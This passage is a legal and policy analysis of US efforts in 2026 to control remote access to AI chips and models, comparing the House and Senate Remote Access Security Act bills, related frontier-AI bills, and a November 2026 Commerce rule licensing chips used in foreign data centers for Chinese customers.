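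Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Kessler described the June controls as a step toward objective standards across the government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

Five Democratic senators raised economic concerns in a letter on August 3 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They warned that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones, and noted that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the suspension. The share price is weak evidence of what customers will do, since investors may have been reacting to other news. The concern is still reasonable, because a business that depends on one model has to plan for losing it. The senators called for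 a statutory framework and asked what notice, chance to present technical evidence, and appeal a company would get in the meantime.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23. Two of the sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had signed the June letter. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to write rules through public notice and comment. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill sets 180-day deadlines for three of these rules, including one on licensing the independent organizations that would check developers' safety plans.

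According to BillTrack50, the bill would also let Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order would fit a failed safeguard better than an export license does, because it would apply to American users as well as foreign ones. The threshold is also higher than the "unacceptable risk" of diversion that Commerce relied on in June. If Anthropic described the problem accurately, Fable 5 would not have come close to meeting it.

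Other members focused on testing and shutdown. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release and voluntary reporting of safety incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down those systems. That bill would have made little difference in June, because Anthropic had already shown that it could switch off a hosted model within hours.

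None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the three appears to amend ECRA, so BIS could probably send another letter like the one of June 12 even if they all passed. The Remote Access Security Act, the main bill that would change how ECRA treats use over a network, had passed the House in January, five months before the order.

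## The Remote Access Security Act

In June, Commerce struggled to apply a law about exports to use over a network. The Remote Access Security Act would remove that difficulty by letting Commerce license remote access as a separate activity, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed one version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. Another version, S. 3519, has been before the Senate Banking Committee since December 2025. The House version could cover almost any online service that an American company sells to foreigners. The Senate version applies almost only to the rental of raw computing power by customers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

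### What counts as remote access in the House bill

H.R. 2683, the *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item subject to US jurisdiction through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

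According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally understands "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" to mean everything subject to the EAR. The item therefore does not have to be on the Commerce Control List, and an EAR99 program on an American server qualifies, as does an AI chip. The foreign person can come from any country and can be in the United States. A Canadian in Seattle who logs in to a server in Virginia fits the definition, although the deemed export rule would not cover that person's use of a program or a chip.

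The serious-risk condition is the main limit, but it is loose because "could" requires only a possibility and the bill lists no risks. Its predecessor, H.R. 8152, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2024), gave examples: training an AI model that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or evade human control; using a quantum computer in ways that threaten national security; and getting access to hacking tools. H.R. 2683 also leaves open whether the Secretary would make one determination for a whole class of items, such as all chips under ECCN 3A090, or judge particular uses and customers. It does not require the Secretary to publish the determination.

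Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, originally proposed a broader version. The April 2025 text in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* had no risk condition and let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation. The House removed that power before passing the bill, so Commerce could no longer extend the term to access without a network, for example. The change matters less than it might seem, because Commerce could still bring nearly any item under the bill by making a determination.

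The House also limited the definition to access that is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". A person who uses a website with no reason to suspect that it runs on controlled chips would probably fall outside it. The phrase is an awkward fit for cloud companies, though, because it describes the customer's access and not the company's decision to supply it. The bill keeps ECRA's requirement that criminal violations be willful, so carelessness could lead to civil penalties at most.

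### How the bill changes the rest of ECRA

The bill inserts remote access into nine other sections of ECRA. The most basic change is to section 1753, which requires the President to control exports. The bill would extend that requirement to foreign persons' remote access. The new requirement would have no effect until the Secretary found a serious risk, because the bill's definition of remote access depends on that finding.

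Under Section 1754, Commerce could prohibit unauthorized remote access, restrict it for listed foreign persons and require licenses for it. The bill also extends the provision behind is-informed letters, so Commerce could write to one company and require a license before foreigners used its product over the internet, without having to argue that such use was an export. ECRA's protection for informational materials would also apply to remote access.

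The bill would amend the penalty section, 1760, to make it a violation to lie to the government in order to get or provide remote access. Commerce could also bar violators from using controlled items remotely or offering others access to them. ECRA's existing penalties would apply. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil maximum is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a large cloud contract. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring cases against foreign parties as well as American ones.

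The bill is less clear about who would have to apply for the license. Some of its amendments mention both using and providing remote access, but the central ones, in section 1753, mention only access by a foreign person. BIS would presumably require the cloud company to apply, since it can find the company more easily than the customer. The Senate bill's licensing provisions avoid this ambiguity by referring to the "provision of remote access" throughout.

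### The narrower Senate bill

Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, sponsored S. 3519, the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It amends largely the same sections of ECRA but defines remote access much more narrowly.

| | H.R. 2683, as the House passed it | S. 3519, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
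| Users | Any foreign person | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; entities located or headquartered there, or whose ultimate parent is; anyone subject to those governments' jurisdiction |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Type of service | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Finding by the Secretary | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" through software |
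| Examples of risk | None | Training AI models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or evading human control; tools for offensive hacking; surveillance that undermines human rights |
| Expiry | None | 10 years after the bill becomes law |
| Oversight | Commerce must inform two committees of planned rules | Commerce must inform Congress of planned rules and publish a report within a year |

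The limit to IaaS relies on a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. An IaaS customer rents processors and storage and can run any software on them, including its own operating system. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider manages the machines and the operating system, and the customer supplies the programs and data. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's program, such as an online word processor or a hosted AI model.

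The words "has demonstrated" could cause more trouble, because a strict reading might prevent Commerce from acting until somebody had already used rented chips to build a dangerous model. A broader reading would let Commerce rely on evidence of what such chips make possible, including models that American companies have trained on them. The examples do not settle the question, because they follow "such as", but a cloud company challenging a control would argue for the strict reading.

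### Four customers

Suppose the developer in Shanghai rents a thousand controlled chips in Virginia to train a model. Both bills cover this once the Secretary has made the necessary finding, because the chips are on the control list and the customer is Chinese, is abroad, and is renting raw computing power. But under the Senate bill, the developer could avoid coverage by switching to a PaaS product that ran the same training program on the same chips.

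The two bills also treat the developer's subsidiaries differently. If the developer set up a Delaware company to sign the rental contract, that company would not be a foreign person under ECRA, because it was organized in the United States. Under the House bill, Commerce would have to argue that the real users were the engineers logging in from Shanghai. The Senate bill covers the Delaware company because its parent is Chinese, if the people using the chips are outside the United States.

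The same developer might instead rent its chips from a Malaysian company in Malaysia. The Senate sponsors had this kind of case most clearly in mind. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), Senator Dave McCormick's office gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas data center, and said Commerce could require a license for it. Both bills should cover the Malaysian rental, since the EAR apply to American chips wherever they are and to most advanced chips made in Taiwan. The 2024 bill removed any doubt by covering items "without regard to the physical location". Neither current bill repeats those words, and a Malaysian operator might argue that the omission leaves its chips outside the law.

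A bigger gap would open if the developer flew its engineers to Malaysia. Engineers working inside the data center would be in the same location as the chips, so their access would not be remote. If they worked from a hotel across the road, whether their access was remote would depend on whether "location" means a building, a city or a country, which neither bill specifies. The natural reading is the building, which would make access from the hotel remote, but a company could still avoid both bills by renting desks inside the data center.

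The third customer is the programmer in Toronto who sends prompts to an American AI model. The Senate bill does not apply, for three reasons: a hosted model is SaaS, Canada is not a country of concern, and model weights have not been on the control list since BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026. If the programmer were in Shanghai, the first and third reasons would still apply. However, a Shanghai company that rented listed chips and ran its own copy of an open-weight model on them would be using IaaS, so the bill could cover it.

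The House bill probably covers the programmer in Toronto, if the Secretary finds a serious risk. Baker McKenzie lists SaaS among the services the bill would let BIS regulate, and the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reaches the same conclusion in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. But the bill does not define "access", so Anthropic could argue that someone who only sees a model's answers does not have access to the model. The 2024 bill would have defeated that argument because it expressly covered remote access "to use the functions of the item". The House dropped those words in the current bill, but the Secretary still has to assess the risk from "use of the item", which suggests that using a model is enough. Commerce could also argue that the user is accessing the chips that run the model, since every prompt uses them.

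Under the House bill, Commerce could have restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with much stronger legal authority than it had in June. The Secretary would only have had to make a determination and send a letter. The bill would not have given Anthropic a right to see the evidence, and it sets no time limit on such an order.

A foreign engineer can design chips with American software that runs on a server in California. Under BIS's 2014 opinion, the software company exports nothing, even if the software is on the control list and the engineer could not lawfully download it. IAPS expects that remote-access authority could change how BIS treats design software. The House bill would let BIS require a license for remote use by an engineer in Shanghai or Munich, even if the software is not on the list.

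The Senate bill would not cover the engineer in Munich. It usually would not cover the engineer in Shanghai either, because the design company runs the software and sells it as SaaS. If the Shanghai engineer's employer rented servers and ran listed design software on them itself, it would be accessing the software through IaaS, and Commerce could require a license. Whether Commerce could require one would thus depend on who manages the software, which has little to do with how useful the software is for designing a chip.

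### Would the House bill put ordinary software under license?

Scott Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, writes that the House bill could significantly disrupt compliance work at cloud companies, which have assumed for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export. In principle, the bill would let Commerce require export licenses for customers who merely log in, something a company selling accounting software in fifty countries has never had to think about.

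Nobody seems to expect Commerce to restrict accounting software, and Baker McKenzie takes the required determination as a sign that the law might not affect all cloud services. That requirement offers only a little reassurance, because the threshold is low and ECRA shields most of BIS's decisions from court review. Supporters have a better argument in how BIS uses its existing power over goods. BIS could already require a license to send nearly any American product to nearly any country, but it lets most buyers receive most EAR99 items without one. It would have little reason to be stricter about online services, and it lacks the staff to review millions of accounts.

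The comparison with goods is imperfect, because a manufacturer that learns of a new license requirement can hold back its next shipment, while a cloud company already has customers using its service. A sudden requirement can force it to shut everyone out, as Anthropic did in June. Latham & Watkins advises cloud companies and their customers to plan for losing access while a license is pending, add protections to their contracts and consider monitoring more closely who uses their systems. Companies would bear some of these costs before BIS wrote any rules.

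The House bill also has wide effects within businesses. If an American company's engineers in Paris use its servers in Virginia, each of them is a foreign person with remote access. BIS could exempt such employees, as it did in its 2025 rule on weights, but the bill does not require it to. The Senate bill would not affect the Paris engineers, but it would cover an American company's laboratory in Beijing because the bill's definition includes any entity located in China.

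The scope of the Senate bill's last category of users is also unclear. A "person subject to the jurisdiction of" the Chinese government might include a Chinese citizen who has lived in Paris for years, or an American who lives in Shanghai. BIS could narrow the category in its rules. Otherwise, cloud companies would have to ask customers about both citizenship and residence, and would probably turn away some harmless ones to be safe.

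### How much should Congress leave to Commerce?

Both bills leave the main policy choices to BIS. The House bill requires the Secretary to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed about planned rules, including the risk they address and their economic effects, but it explicitly does not require the committees' approval.

This is unlikely to be a constitutional problem. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts have accepted very general principles, especially on national security. The Supreme Court rejected another such challenge in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A finding of "serious risk to the national security" would very probably meet that standard.

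Chips and cloud services change faster than statutes, which is an argument for letting BIS choose performance thresholds. BIS rewrote its technical test for AI chips only a year after creating it, and Congress could hardly have kept up. But the pace of change is a much weaker argument for letting BIS choose whether the law applies to Chinese companies renting AI chips or to everyone in the world who uses American software. Congress can make that choice itself, as the Senate bill does.

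The Senate bill also makes it easier for Congress to correct mistakes. The authority it grants would expire after ten years, and Commerce would have to consult the public and, within the first year, publish a report on how to cut compliance costs, protect privacy and speed up licensing. A single report is a modest check, and ten years is a long time in AI, but the expiry date would eventually force Congress to review how BIS had used the power, which nothing in the House bill would do.

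### The opposite complaint

IAPS supports giving BIS authority over rented computing power but thinks the Senate bill is too narrow to work. Under the bill, a company would need a license to train a model on rented bare servers but could train the same model on a managed platform (platform as a service, or PaaS) without one. IAPS wants the Senate to add PaaS to the definition, including machine-learning services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would still limit the bill to listed items, because a law that is too broad "risks handing the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services".

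The criticism of the IaaS limit is convincing. Large cloud companies sell both kinds of service, often on the same chips, so a Chinese developer could avoid the control by choosing a different product from the same provider. The control would then mostly burden customers who did not know about the alternative.

The wording IAPS proposes, however, could bring some hosted models under the Senate bill, even though IAPS treats SaaS as a separate question. Many cloud platforms let customers fine-tune closed models and then run them through an API, which arguably lets the customer "operate" a model. Congress could prevent this by limiting the added services to those where customers run models whose weights they supply or receive.

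IAPS warns about overreach but is still somewhat open to covering SaaS. It thinks Congress could use the bill to define what BIS can and cannot do about access to AI models, so that the government would rely less on powers that do not fit them. This argument has some merit after the June order, which Commerce based on rules about military intelligence. But a useful law on hosted models would need deadlines, a way to appeal and standards for when a model is dangerous. Neither version of the bill has any of these, and adding SaaS without them would make orders like the one in June easier to issue.

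The most sensible bill would combine the Senate's limits on items and users with the House's "could pose" test, which would let Commerce act before a disaster. It would also cover PaaS, subject to the restriction above, and leave hosted models to a separate bill. Such a bill would cover the Shanghai developer in both Virginia and Malaysia without affecting the programmer in Toronto or the engineer in Munich.

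### Two House votes and a defense bill

The House first passed the Remote Access Security Act, as H.R. 8152, on September 9, 2024. It did so by voice vote, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, so there is no record of who voted for it. Akin Gump's *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024) describes the bill as part of a package on China led by Speaker Mike Johnson. The Senate Banking Committee received the bill the day after the House vote, and it went no further before that Congress ended.

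Lawler introduced H.R. 2683 in April 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 that month. The full House debated it on January 12, 2026, under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill passed 369–22.

All four members who spoke supported the bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Lawler argued that export controls are only as strong as their weakest link, and that the Chinese Communist Party could use the cloud to sidestep them. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said that if you cannot buy a chip, "you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, blamed President Trump for part of the problem, saying his administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it and had loosened controls on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United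 Arab Emirates. The 22 members who voted no did not explain their objections in the debate.

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and a cosponsor, gave the most detailed account of the bill, but he took his definition of remote access and his three examples of dangerous uses from the Senate bill. He told the House that remote access meant access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. His wording closely follows a press release that McCormick's office had issued a month earlier. Members who relied on his speech would have thought the bill covered only those four countries, but a court would follow the bill's text, which covers foreigners from every country.

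Outside Congress, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorses both versions and cites the same four countries to explain why they are needed. It also repeats McCormick's claim that BIS has "no authority" to require a license when a foreign company trains a model on controlled chips. That overstates the gap, because BIS's end-use and US-person controls already apply to some military and weapons-related training. Amo more carefully told the House that current laws do not "explicitly cover" remote access.

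Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, joined McCormick and Wyden as sponsors of S. 3519. Baker McKenzie doubted that the subject was important enough to get time on the Senate floor but thought the bill might pass by unanimous consent, a quick route that any one senator can block. Neither version appears to have come to a vote in the Banking Committee. In June 2026 two House members proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

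The defense bill, which Congress passes every year, offered another route to passage. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, named three export control bills that senators planned to include in it: the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China; the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after export; and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act was not among them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version that month, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

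On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled his support for adding the chip bills to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). These bills may bring some form of remote-access control, since the AI Overwatch Act now includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Negotiators were expected to release the final defense bill within days. Until they do, it is unclear whether this language would give BIS the general authority in S. 3519 or only a narrower power over certain chips abroad.

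H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce new bills, and the House would have to pass the measure a third time. Commerce has already acted on part of the problem through an interim final rule, which Dille (2026) described in November in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

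## The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license for advanced AI chips that will do large amounts of work for Chinese companies in other countries' data centers. BIS issued the rule without waiting for the Remote Access Security Act. Its old opinions treat renting out computing power as a service outside the EAR, and the new rule does not withdraw them. The rule controls the chips, which are items under any reading of ECRA, and requires a license depending on whose work they will do. A company may therefore need a license to ship chips to Osaka for a Shanghai developer's use, or to reassign chips already there, though the developer needs no permission to log in to the server.

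This is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may revise it after reading public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (A recent executive order made "super intelligence" the government's official term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write.

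*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere. US officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was late to restrict sales to it. The older rules prohibited diverting the chips but generally allowed renting them out, which the new rule addresses.

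### Two earlier steps

BIS had already used chip licenses to control remote use. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within both limits. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. For each chip model, the total computing power it ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers.

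Several conditions concern remote users of the chips. The applicant must list any planned IaaS customers that are, or whose ultimate parent is, in China, Russia or six other places. The buyer must screen its customers and keep out military users and companies on the Entity List. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its IaaS customers may transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give military users or Entity List companies remote access to such models.

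The conditions on trained models apply to a model of any size and to its use over the internet, whereas the 2025 control on weights had a threshold of 10^26 operations and did not cover hosted access. But the conditions bind only companies that need a license and want this kind of review. A Japanese cloud company that bought the same chips without a license had accepted no conditions and could rent the chips to the developer in Shanghai.

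The second step concerned chips that Chinese companies buy for their own use abroad. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company was located elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement, for the more powerful chips, into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had also stopped applying.

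*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and dated May 31, states that a Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary still needed a license for its chips. BIS added that, "until further notice", "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. The guidance did not address chips that a Malaysian or Japanese company owned and rented to a Chinese one.

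### Licensing chips by their end use

The November rule created section 744.24 of the EAR, which covers those rentals. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if the party doing so knows that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power (more than 12,000,000 TPP) to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered there.

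Suppose an American firm is about to ship 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a cloud company in Osaka, and the buyer mentions that the Shanghai developer will rent 1,000 of them. The firm now has knowledge of the end use and needs a license. If the buyer plans to serve only Japanese banks, and nothing suggests otherwise, section 744.24 does not apply to the shipment.

Six months later, the Osaka company signs up the Shanghai developer after all. It needs a license before it provides the service, even though the chips do not move and the American firm has no part in the deal. The law treats this change of end use as an in-country transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the company holding the chips was not a party to the original sale.

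The Osaka company might object that nothing has changed, since it was already in the rental business. That objection seems weak, because BIS has defined serving these customers as a separate end use and ECRA gives the agency broad discretion to define end uses. Still, the company would not have this argument under a law that licensed remote access directly.

The control also has no de minimis exemption. A $1 million foreign-made machine containing $200,000 in American AI chips would ordinarily fall under the 25 percent limit for China. Under section 744.24, the chips remain subject to the license requirement inside the machine, so a seller that knows of the forbidden use cannot rely on that limit.

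Whether the rule covers a customer depends more on where the customer is headquartered than on where it operates. The Paris office of a Chinese company is covered, while the Shanghai branch of a French bank ordinarily is not. The rule also covers indirect access, so a covered customer could not avoid it by renting through a reseller in Dubai. A start-up that Chinese founders run from Singapore is harder to classify, but it appears to fall outside the rule if it has no Chinese parent and its headquarters really are in Singapore.

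BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, for which the January rule kept a presumption of denial. Oddly, BIS would presume denial if the Shanghai developer wanted to put H200s in its own data center in Japan, but would review the application case by case if the developer wanted to rent them from a Japanese company or have them shipped from the United States to Shanghai.

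The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption lets Chinese online retailers keep using their foreign servers. But recommender systems can run on the same chips as language models, and some companies, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, develop both. If a company switched its exempt chips to training a language model, the data center would need a license for the new use.

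Data centers that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A data center that carries on as before has not exported anything or changed the chips' end use, so it is not clear that it would be violating the license requirement. That may be why BIS chose to threaten future restrictions, which can still make it very hard for the operator to buy more chips.

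### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

Nvidia's specifications give the H100 a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (The data sheet also advertises twice that figure, for a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, but BIS does not count it.) Since this figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, the TPP is simply 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold therefore comes to

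12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

No real training run keeps its chips at their peak. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent of peak for its Llama 3.1-405B model, so 40 percent is a fair assumption. At that rate, 758 chips perform

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

Reaching the 2025 rule's 10^26 operations with these chips would take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or ten and a half years.

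Fewer chips reach the limit if they are newer, but training takes just as long. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000, so 333 of them reach the limit. They would also need ten and a half years, because a fixed TPP at a given bit length is a fixed number of operations per second, whatever the hardware. Training with 8-bit numbers would cut the time to a little over five years if the chips stayed equally busy, because the same TPP then allows twice as many operations per second.

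A developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold, to finish 10^26 operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers. A customer who stays under the threshold at one data center therefore could not realistically train a model of that size there.

A customer could still train a smaller model with few enough chips to stay under the threshold. By the 2025 rule's formula, training DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading American models in late 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A customer with 758 H100s could perform that many in roughly four months. DeepSeek's own figure of about 2.8 million chip-hours, on a version of the H100 with the same peak speed, implies about five months with 758 chips. The same customer could also run a sizable service for using models. If a large model needs ten chips just to hold it in memory, 758 chips could run 75 copies.

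A developer could try to avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places, so BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one large model across ten sites would require constant communication between them, so sites that one operator had connected for this purpose would probably count as linked. It is less clear whether the sites would count as linked if they belonged to ten unrelated operators and only the customer's software connected them. A developer running separate experiments, or answering users' questions in ten cities, may not need to connect the sites at all.

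Descriptions of the rule also differ on whether a data center must add up the computing power available to all its Chinese customers. BIS refers in its introduction to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to the total for "companies". On the first reading, a large data center could provide 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, which would at least make it easier to show how much those customers can use.

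The threshold seems reasonable if the aim is to stop leading Chinese companies from training their largest models abroad. But it is too high to deny them useful computing power, and BIS stated a broader aim of preventing both the training and the running of advanced models. A much lower limit would catch more of that work, but data centers would also have to investigate many small customers.

### The requirement for five countries

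The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

At the same time, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and restored the narrower list of destinations that had applied before it. So for most chips going to places such as Japan and much of Europe, exporters mainly need to consider who will own or use the chips. To ship them to Malaysia, exporters need a license unless an exception applies.

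The main exception is for companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there. An American cloud company can bring chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says must happen monthly. A Malaysian competitor has to apply for a license to get the same chips. But section 744.24 still requires the American company to get a license if its Malaysian chips will serve the Shanghai developer above the threshold.

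BIS has some reason to trust American companies more, since it can inspect their records and punish them more easily than it can foreign companies. The exception also gives American companies a large commercial advantage over local operators, some of which have never done anything wrong.

A license requirement lets BIS see large purchases before the chips arrive, and BIS could attach conditions on remote users like those in the January rule. Those conditions would help with rentals too small to fall under section 744.24. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. According to Tang, Malaysia's trade ministry had said a few days earlier that the country would not let anyone use it to get around export controls.

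The rule also concerns Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and have foreign factories make them. Factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a license.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule's largest gap is in the United States. Renting out a chip that stays in Virginia involves no export, reexport or in-country transfer, and shipping a chip there from a Taiwanese factory is an import, not a reexport. The Shanghai developer can therefore still rent a thousand H100s in Virginia for ordinary commercial work, although the same rental in Osaka now needs a license.

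If BIS regards Chinese companies' access to this much computing power as a danger, the exception for American data centers is hard to defend on security grounds. A model trained in Virginia is just as useful in Shanghai, and the developer can download the weights when training finishes. The rule even gives Chinese companies a reason to move their training to the United States. The exception does have some advantages, since US authorities can get a provider's records and stop the service much more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia, and the rental income goes to companies in the United States. But the better explanation for the exception is that existing law gave BIS no simple way to cover American data centers.

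Renting chips in the United States remains possible, so the title of the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) overstates the rule's effect. In it, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule an important step and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to China, although BIS has been willing to consider H200 sales there since January.

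The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover those rentals, but the rule already covers a few cases that the bills miss. The following table compares the rule and the bills. For the bills, "yes" means that BIS could require a license once the Secretary had found a serious risk.

| Case | November rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Shanghai developer rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No | Yes | Yes |
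| It rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It rents 500 H100s in Osaka | No | Yes | Yes |
| It trains on 1,000 H100s in Osaka through a managed platform (PaaS) | Probably | Yes | No |
| Its engineers fly to Osaka and use 1,000 H100s inside the data center | Yes | No | No |
| A programmer in Toronto uses an American company's hosted model in Virginia | No | Probably | No |

The rule covers the managed platform better because BIS wrote it in terms of computing power supplied and did not limit it to one kind of cloud contract. It covers the visiting engineers because the license applies to chips used to do work for a Chinese company, wherever that company's staff are. Congress could adopt both features.

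The rule does not give BIS control over hosted models in general. It also removed the only ECCN for model weights. A Chinese company that sends a huge volume of prompts to a model in a foreign data center might gain indirect access to a significant amount of computing power, but BIS's stated concern is access to chips for training and running advanced models. A law on remote access would give BIS a clearer basis for deciding such cases, and the House version would give it a much broader one.

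Congress could also settle how far BIS's old opinions still apply. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. Renting out computing power is still not an export, but cloud companies that rent it to certain customers can need an export license for the machines.

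### Were the earlier rentals legal?

According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access. If those arrangements needed licenses all along, suppliers and operators could face penalties for business they had thought was lawful. If not, the license requirement for rentals began in November 2026.

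The companies can cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley also reads the earlier law as allowing such rentals. BIS has helped their argument by calling section 744.24 a "new control" and a "logical extension" of existing ones, since it would not have needed to extend controls that already covered every rental.

The best argument on the other side rests on the November 2023 requirement, which BIS described in May 2026 as applying to chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian firm bought 10,000 chips, put them in a building designed for one Chinese tenant, and gave that tenant sole use of them for their expected life, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant from the start. That argument is plausible for such an arrangement, but it fits poorly when an ordinary cloud company buys chips for many customers and later rents some to a Chinese one.

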